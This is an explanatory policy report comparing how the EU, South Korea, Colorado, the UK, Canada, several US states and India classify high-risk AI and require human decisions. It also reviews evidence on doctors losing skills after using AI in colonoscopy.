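| Critical infrastructure | Running a safety function of the electricity supply | Only protecting the same network from hackers |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place | Sorting applications by the level of study applied for |
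| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Scheduling their interviews |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness from its accounts |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Detecting money laundering at an accounting firm with a legal duty to look for it |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine an asylum claim | Filing the scanned documents in fixed folders |
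| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge to apply the law to a case | Removing names from judgments |

The examples in the right-hand column come from the Commission's draft or, for infrastructure and justice, from the recitals that explain the Act.

A system's accuracy doesn't affect its place in this table. Software that ranked job applicants perfectly would be as high-risk as software that ranked them badly. This makes sense because the high-risk rules require the company selling the system to test it and document the results. Without those rules, an employer might have no way to tell whether the software it bought ranks applicants well.

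Annex III overlaps only partly with the tasks that philosophers and the public want to keep with people. It covers judging and similar work in private dispute resolution, so a machine that issues arbitration awards would very probably be high-risk in the EU. It does not list friendship, comfort or pastoral care. Legislators chose uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A chatbot that consoles a hospital patient may harm none of these, even if the patient wanted a friend to come.

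General-purpose models are harder to classify because their makers do not design them for any one use. In its draft, the European Commission is stricter about them than device regulators are. If a company presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not change this if the company's advertising promotes that use. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants may also take on a provider's duties, because it has changed the system's intended purpose.

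### How can the Commission add a use?

Article 7 allows the Commission to amend the list without new legislation. To add a use, it has to show that the use belongs to one of the eight areas and that its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Article 7 gives eleven criteria for judging the risk, including these three:

- How autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that might cause harm.
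- How much the people affected depend on the outcome, particularly if they cannot reasonably opt out.
- How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible.

Other criteria include how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, how much power its users have over the people affected, and how large its benefits are likely to be.

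Software that chooses tenants for private landlords is a possible addition to Annex III. The annex has no entry for renting a home, although a tool that scores a tenant's finances may count as credit scoring. Applicants cannot opt out of the software if most landlords in a city use it, and a family that loses a flat to someone else is unlikely to get it back. Both points favour adding the use. The case is weaker if letting agents read every application and often disregard the ranking. The Commission can only add uses within the existing areas, so it would also have to argue that housing is an essential private service.

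A chatbot sold as a companion or spiritual adviser falls outside the eight areas, so the Commission could not add it to the high-risk list under Article 7, however strong the case for regulating it. The European Parliament and national governments would have to change the Act. The eleven criteria for adding uses also don't cover what happens to the skills of the people who used to do the work.

The Commission can also remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. If recruitment software became demonstrably fairer than recruiters, for example, its makers could argue for taking this use off the list, but they could not exempt their own product on that ground.

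### The exemption for minor tasks

Much of the work in these areas is clerical. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system with a listed use if it meets at least one of four conditions. The examples are from the Commission's draft or the Act's recitals:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting incomplete forms so that officials can return them.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as by making the wording of a finished decision clearer without changing the outcome.
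3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. For example, it finds anomalies in how a teacher has graded.
4. It prepares for an assessment, such as by finding the legal provisions that apply to a type of benefit claim without analysing anyone's claim.

A system that profiles people is not exempt, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that looks for bias in a company's past hiring decisions can be exempt if it works on anonymous records, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates individual recruiters.

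Companies decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exception. They have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a company that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The draft says the conditions must be read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But a system that meets a condition faces no further test of whether it is dangerous.

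The exemption covers the first of the four stages that human factors engineers use, gathering and organising information, and mostly ends when software starts to analyse an individual case. In the experiments on automation, the drawbacks grew most at the next boundary, between analysis and choice, so the Act is stricter than those experiments alone would justify. One reason for being stricter is that a recruiter with 500 applications and a score for each will probably read only the highest-scoring ones, so most applicants will be rejected on their score alone.

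### Two versions of one recruitment tool

Suppose a company sells software to employers who receive hundreds of applications for every vacancy. The basic version extracts degrees and previous jobs from applicants' CVs and stores them in a searchable database. The premium version also scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters the five with the highest scores.

| Question | Basic version | Premium version |
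|---|---|---|
| Is the use prohibited? | No | No, unless it also infers applicants' emotions from video interviews |
| Is the use in Annex III? | Yes, it analyses job applications | Yes, it also evaluates candidates |
| Does it meet one of the four conditions? | Yes, it only organises information | No, its scores influence who gets an interview |
| Does it profile people? | No | Yes, it predicts how well they would suit the job |
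| Result | Exempt | High-risk |

The draft contains close equivalents of both versions, with the same results. The premium version stays high-risk even if recruiters are free to ignore its scores, because the scores are a main input to their decision.

Other examples in the draft suggest that the boundary is less clear than the table makes it look. One tool takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, searches CVs and professional websites, and returns a shortlist of matching candidates. The Commission considers this tool high-risk, yet a recruiter who searched the basic version's database by the same criteria might get much the same shortlist. Presumably it matters whether the recruiter or the software does the matching, but that is hard to establish if the search function itself runs on a language model. The draft is also inconsistent about why the database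 is exempt, since it describes the task as procedural but cites the condition for preparatory tasks.

The company could not avoid the rules by dividing the premium version into separate modules that extract, compare and sort. The European Commission would treat linked systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, even if some would be exempt on their own. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. An agent may turn down an applicant through steps that each look clerical: opening a file, copying out some dates, comparing them with a job advertisement and drafting a rejection.

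### Does a human reviewer change the class?

Under the Commission's draft, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding human review, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor. The Commission does consider human override under Article 7 when it decides whether to list a use, but a company has to classify its product before selling it, when nobody knows how carefully customers will review its output. If review changed the class, an employer could avoid the rules by having someone approve a hundred rankings an hour.

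South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in one of eleven areas. Ten are fairly specific, such as drinking water, medical devices, and evaluations that affect individuals' rights, including those for jobs and loans. The eleventh lets the government add other areas by decree.

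Under the science ministry's guidelines, a company with a system in one of these areas must also assess whether the system could have a significant effect before classing it as high-impact. The lawyer Eichen writes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, but is more likely to be if the review is only a formality. In some sectors, human review does not affect the classification. For decisions about individuals, whether the harm is recoverable also counts under the guidelines.

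*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that ministry officials described high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors. They said that no service in the country qualified yet, but expected that self-driving cars that need no human driver in defined conditions might qualify later.

The Korean approach more closely tracks whether a machine or a person really makes the decision. It also gives companies a reason to invest in proper review, because it can spare them other duties. But it relies on companies to judge honestly whether their customers' reviewers are attentive, and automation bias can affect reviewers who believe they are deciding for themselves. The EU's approach avoids that problem, but its classification of a system doesn't take into account whether an employer's recruiters read every application.

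### Colorado's consequential decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems, the first in the United States to be billed as comprehensive. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, attributes the change to concerns about overregulation and notes that companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments.

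The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), replaces the high-risk category with a class of "consequential" decisions. These are decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Some decisions about prices and other terms also count. The law covers automated technology that "materially influences" such a decision, which means that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

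An employer's duties in Colorado therefore depend on what it does with the software. If recruiters use the premium version's scores, the employer has to notify applicants in advance. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it has to explain the part the software played. The applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision, which the employer must arrange "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the recruiters never look at the scores, the employer has no duties to applicants under this law.

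The duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The three laws would treat the recruitment tool differently depending on how employers use it:

| How the employer uses the tool | EU | South Korea | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organises CVs for recruiters to search | Exempt | Probably not high-impact | Not covered |
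| Ranks applicants, and a recruiter reads every application and decides | High-risk | Generally not high-impact | Covered if the ranking affects the outcome |
| Ranks applicants and rejects the lowest without anyone reading their applications | High-risk | Probably high-impact | Covered |

Colorado's test is hardest to apply to the middle row. A recruiter who has seen a ranking may sincerely believe it made no difference. To check, the employer would have to compare recruiters' choices with and without the ranking, and few employers are likely to do that.

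Another weak point is Colorado's exclusion for tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review in administrative work. A tool that leaves an applicant's on-time payments out of a loan summary might fall under this exclusion, even though the summary nearly determines the bank officer's decision. The EU would exempt the same tool only if it did not materially influence the outcome.

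### When will the EU's requirements apply?

Companies do not yet have to meet the EU's high-risk requirements. The requirements for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

One reason was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, authorities presume that a company complies if it follows official standards. European Parliament Research reports that the two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission's draft guidelines were also late.

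### Is it better to list uses or to set criteria?

The main advantage of a list is that a company can check it before building anything, and so can an applicant's lawyer. That advantage is limited, because the Commission's draft takes more than 140 pages to explain the eight areas of Annex III and the example of the searchable database is still unclear. But software for ranking job applicants is clearly high-risk even without that explanation.

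Lists also leave gaps. Annex III covers life and health insurance but not car insurance, while Colorado's law covers all insurance and home rentals. Colorado's law has no domain for courts. South Korea's list mentions employment only as an example of an evaluation that affects individuals. An (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that in the summer of 2026, eleven legislators proposed adding AI that significantly affects job placement, work allocation and personnel management. Annex III already includes many such uses.

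Criteria can cover a use that nobody foresaw, but companies may not know in advance whether their systems meet them. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT issued revised guidelines for deciding which AI is high-impact a week after the AI Basic Act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines*, 2026). A company can ask the ministry whether its system is high-impact, but the answer does not bind the courts. Ten months after the law took effect, critics still complained that it was unclear who had to manage which systems (Kim, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026).

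The EU sensibly has companies mostly apply a list, while the Commission applies the open-ended criteria when it revises that list. The Commission can gather evidence from many companies and consult the people affected, whereas a company judging its own product has an interest in finding that it isn't high-risk. Companies do make that judgement themselves under the four conditions in Article 6(3).

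Critics who find the EU's list too narrow have focused on that exception. In 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, urged legislators to remove it, arguing that companies should not decide whether the rules apply to them. The final Act keeps the exception but denies it to systems that profile people and requires companies that use it to register. These limits probably prevent the most serious abuses, since software that scores or ranks individuals will usually profile them. They do less to prevent software from influencing a decision by selecting what the official sees.

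Korean critics have a similar complaint about who has duties under the law. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, the government's draft decree treats hospitals, employers and banks that use AI as "users", who need not explain the AI's part in a diagnosis, a hiring decision or a loan. Hiring can therefore be on the high-risk list without giving a rejected applicant any claim against the employer.

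Critics who think these laws cover too many uses worry mainly about cost. Testing and documentation are expensive, and a small company may abandon a hiring tool that would have treated applicants more fairly than recruiters do. Keeping people in charge to avoid paperwork can do as much harm as using a bad tool. But a company knows when its tool has been wrongly classed as high-risk and can complain, whereas an applicant wrongly rejected by an unregulated tool may never learn that software was involved. That is a good reason to err towards a long list of high-risk uses while keeping the duties for the less dangerous ones inexpensive, starting with telling people that a machine helped to decide.

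## Where does the law require a person to decide?

A company that sells a high-risk system has to test and document it, but its customers may usually let the system decide. Fewer rules give a person a part in the decision itself. Some of these entitle anyone affected by a decision to have a person review it. Others require organisations to have staff oversee a system, or allow only a licensed professional or a judge to do a particular task. Legislators had different reasons for involving a person, so more accurate machines would weaken the case for some of these rules much more than for others.

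### The European right not to be subject to a machine's decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Three conditions must all hold, according to CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice:

1. There is a decision about the person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
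3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a website automatically refuses a credit application.

The regulation allows such decisions in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Narrower exceptions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

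Article 22 therefore does not always require a person to make the decision. A lender that can show it needs automatic decisions to offer loans may let a machine decide first and provide a person only to applicants who ask. In such cases, the article protects the applicant's right to contest the decision.

A company could also argue that the article doesn't apply because its software only produced a score and somebody else decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took this position after a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the decisions.

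A German court found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. It referred the dispute to the Court of Justice, which had never interpreted Article 22 before, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank gives it a "determining role".

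The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody invokes the right.

Under the ruling, the test is what influenced the outcome, not who signed the letter, which makes it harder to pass off a machine's decision as a clerk's. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells rankings of job applicants, if employers nearly always follow them. The ruling is less clear about a bank that reviews the files of people with low scores and then turns down two thirds of them. It also makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers behave, which the agency may not be able to observe.

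The Court's reasons for the rule mostly concern performance, and it mentions discrimination and the need to minimise errors. A more accurate machine would weaken both concerns, but Article 22 has no exception for accuracy, so the rule would still apply even without much of its justification. A flawless credit score would fall under the same prohibition, and an applicant could still demand to be heard.

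Courts have enforced the requirement that a person decide in some cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement Uber described in deactivating drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic, so the decisions were automated. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice left the German court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

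The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier. National governments seem to have been reluctant. A draft compromise from early 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed on their joint position on the data protection changes in October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

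### The looser British rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new provisions apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

Articles 22A to 22D of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now generally allow an organisation to let a machine alone make a significant decision about someone, provided the organisation informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation may still do this only with the person's explicit consent or under narrow legal conditions.

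A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The articles do not define the phrase, though they require organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations specifying whether a type of case has meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to require proper review or to accept a quick glance.

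For now, the most detailed test is in *Meaningful human involvement*, from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The test is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who helped design a model for scoring applicants does not count, because they did that work long before the applicant applied.

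The ICO applied this test to employers that recruit with automated tools. It dealt with more than 30 of them, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

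In one case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made them. Two applicants for the same job can therefore have different rights, depending on whether anyone seriously considered their applications.

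The candidates with the strongest rights are also the least likely to learn about them. An employer that believes its managers decide will not tell candidates rated red that a machine rejected them, so few will ask for a person to review the decision. The ICO has told employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision on every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

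The rules give employers an odd incentive to arrange meaningful human review, because they then no longer owe candidates these safeguards. The safeguards let a candidate contest a rejection by a machine, but not one by a recruiter who reviewed the application and judged it badly. This difference makes sense if the rules are meant to protect people from decisions by machines, but less sense if they are meant to let people challenge important decisions about their lives.

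The ICO's draft guidance on the new articles, *What is ADM?* (2026), lists risks that mostly concern the machine's performance, such as bias, errors that spread quickly to large numbers of people, and treating someone as typical of a group when they are not. It also mentions that people may not understand how an organisation reached a decision about them, which would be a problem even if the decision were right. As in the EU, the safeguards apply however accurate the system is.

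In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British law does not protect people adequately. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to disagree and enough time to do so.

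The committee's standard is stricter than the ICO's. A recruiter with the authority and competence to overrule a score may still anchor on it. Recruiters could avoid this by recording their own view before they see the score, but that would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

The committee would also require organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). This would help the red candidates, who cannot contest a machine's decision if they do not know a machine made it. The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

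### Duties on the organisations that run the system

A person can use Article 22 of the GDPR only after finding out about a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, requiring companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system where appropriate. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

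Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to make or approve each decision. A bank could let software refuse loans while a trained employee watches and can intervene, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit those refusals if the software made them alone. Both laws can apply to the same decision, so a bank could comply with the AI Act and still violate the GDPR.

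The Act has one stricter rule, for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. If such a system matches a suspect to a face in recorded street footage, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The reason given in the Act's recitals is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match may do the most damage.

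How much a second person adds depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly accept 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept 4%, so 40 out of 1,000 false matches would get through instead of 200. But both reviewers look at the same blurred image and know that the system has proposed a match, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the true figure will be between 40 and 200.

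Oversight under Article 14 is meant to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". AP (2025), a consultation paper by the Dutch data protection authority, uses this passage to help explain what makes human intervention meaningful. Since the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risks, a more accurate system might justify lighter oversight, but oversight would still be required until the Commission removed the use from the high-risk list in Annex III.

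Article 14's requirements for listed uses start only in December 2027, so nobody has yet tested how authorities will enforce them. Companies that break them can then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how to comply or how authorities will enforce the rule. An authority can check that a company has trained its overseers and given them a stop button much more easily than it can check whether an overseer who often presses the button gets into trouble for slowing down the work.

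Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, is more specific about when a person must decide. A department fills in a questionnaire about its system before using it, and the result places the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effect on people's rights, health or economic interests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
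| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, hard to reverse and lasting | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person must make the final decision |

The directive aims to reduce risks and to make decisions more accurate and consistent, but it separates level II from level III mainly by how serious and lasting the effects are. A system that determined eligibility for a permanent disability pension would need a human decision-maker however rarely it made mistakes, so the requirement would remain as machines improved.

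At levels III and IV, an official who signed recommendations without reading them would comply with the directive's wording but hardly serve its purpose. Enforcement is also mostly internal to government. Departments complete and publish their own assessments, supervised by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee behind the directive. Publication lets journalists and lawyers check the assessments, but a department still has an incentive to answer the questions so that its system is rated level II.

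Some Canadian systems divide decisions between software and people by outcome. Canada's immigration department has used software that could find routine visitor visa applicants eligible, but only an officer could refuse an application. This protects applicants from an unjust refusal by a machine, but an officer who sees only the applications that the software did not find eligible may start to assume that something is wrong with those applications.

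### Work that only a professional may do

California applies the same division to health insurance. Insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so. The law does not stop software from approving a treatment.

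This asymmetry is sensible, because the two errors harm different parties. Wrongly approving a scan costs the insurer money, while wrongly refusing one saves the insurer money and may leave a patient without a diagnosis. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history and needs. That argument rests largely on how well the software performs, so a model that read complete medical records better than a hurried doctor would weaken it. But the law makes no exception for such a model, so the legislature would have to amend the law to allow one.

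California's law is more precise than most about what the reviewer must consider: the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. It sets no minimum time for the review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim in a large batch they rejected, though Cigna disputed the account. A reviewer working at that speed could not have considered any of the three things the law requires. State regulators can inspect insurers' software, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime. But proving a breach would probably require records of how long reviewers spent on each file.

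Illinois goes further for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with some conditions, for support such as keeping notes. They may use an AI-drafted treatment plan if they review and approve it, but they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically.

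The Act therefore sets two standards of human involvement. AI can help with a treatment plan if a therapist reviews it, but the therapist must conduct the conversation itself, even if the AI would be closely supervised. This is close to Weizenbaum's position, but the Act's stated reason is to protect people from unlicensed and unqualified providers. A chatbot with an excellent clinical record would undermine that reason but not Weizenbaum's. Illinois could then license such systems, as it licenses people, and would have to decide whether the Act was meant to ensure competence or human company.

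The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It leaves out pastoral care and friendship, presumably because no profession controls who may offer them, even though these are what philosophers and the public are most reluctant to hand over. As with device rules, a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the ban if its maker never offers it as therapy. The state's licensing department can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

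India's Supreme Court has proposed the broadest of the three rules that reserve decisions for people. Its draft regulations on AI in courts, published for consultation in June 2026, would require AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority", according to the blogger rawveg (2026) in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*. Courts could use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and checking documents. They could not use it to decide cases, pass sentence, predict reoffending, assess eligibility for bail or judge whether a witness is credible, and no authority could relax these bans.

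The EU permits software that helps a judge apply the law to a case, but the Indian draft would ban even a risk score that a judge was free to ignore. The ban would avoid the question of how much a score influenced a decision, which the Court of Justice faced in the SCHUFA case. Other software could still affect a verdict, for example if a research tool missed the defence's best precedent.

The passages quoted from the draft justify the bans by the independent authority of a duly appointed judicial officer and do not mention error rates. By that reasoning, the bans would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They could do serious harm in a country with more than 56 million pending cases, where a defendant may wait years for a hearing. The draft proposes automating clerical work to reduce that harm, but how much this would help depends on whether clerks or judges are the bottleneck.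 The draft was issued for consultation and did not bind any court.

### Who decides to use force?

Of all the decisions AI might make, philosophers have argued most persistently that a person must make the decision to kill, but no treaty specifically requires this. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

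Negotiators will have to settle what a person must do. A rule could require a soldier to approve each target, or it could let a commander choose an area, a period and a type of target and leave the weapon to find the targets. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons was closer to the second approach. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could vary with the weapon and the situation.

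The justification negotiators choose will affect how long the rule makes sense. If its purpose is to protect civilians, a government whose weapons hit fewer civilians than its soldiers do will ask for an exemption and have a good argument for one. If its purpose is to ensure that someone answers for every death, or that someone kills for the right reasons, better targeting is irrelevant. Governments that disagree about the purpose may still accept the same wording, but they would then disagree about what it permits once the weapons improved.

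Enforcement would be difficult under either justification. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and the convention has no inspectors. Even if it had them, they would have trouble checking these weapons, because a drone that waits for a soldier's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and an army could turn the first into the second with a software update.

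## What is lost when the person is removed?

Laws that keep a person in a decision are based on the assumption that something would go wrong without one, which could happen in at least five ways. People who stop doing a task may lose the skill. A machine may carry out an instruction that an employee would have refused. One model that replaces many separate decision-makers may repeat the same mistake everywhere. People harmed by a decision may find nobody who can explain or correct it. There may also be nobody to listen to them or make an exception.

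Researchers have run large experiments on refusal, but the evidence on accountability comes mostly from government scandals, and there is little evidence on how much people value being heard. A model that made no errors at the task would eliminate some of the harm, but the rest would remain or even grow.

### Do people lose skills they stop using?

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer practiced because a machine did the work. The best-known medical study of this is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

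*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021, after which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The same 19 highly experienced doctors carried out both sets, and their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although its true size could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

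It is much less certain that AI caused the fall, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The centres also became busier, with examinations rising from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues say that Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture.

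A further doubt arises because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such tools had raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate both with and without the tool, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully in both cases. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in them had grown used to the tool and did worse without it. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, and they later described the study as generating a hypothesis.

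Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they gave it up. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
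| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but had got into the habit of waiting for the tool to mark them.

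The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. In addition, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Beginners face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. But a retrospective study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that those who had trained with an AI detection tool did better in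 later colonoscopies than those who had trained without one. The two results may be compatible. A tool that marks a growth shows trainees what to look for, but they still have to steer the camera and remove the growth, whereas an assistant that writes the code can leave a programmer with nothing to practise.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that clinicians lose skills in only one study, from Poland. It is reasonable to expect some loss of skill from long use of AI, but nobody yet knows how large it is or how quickly practice reverses it.

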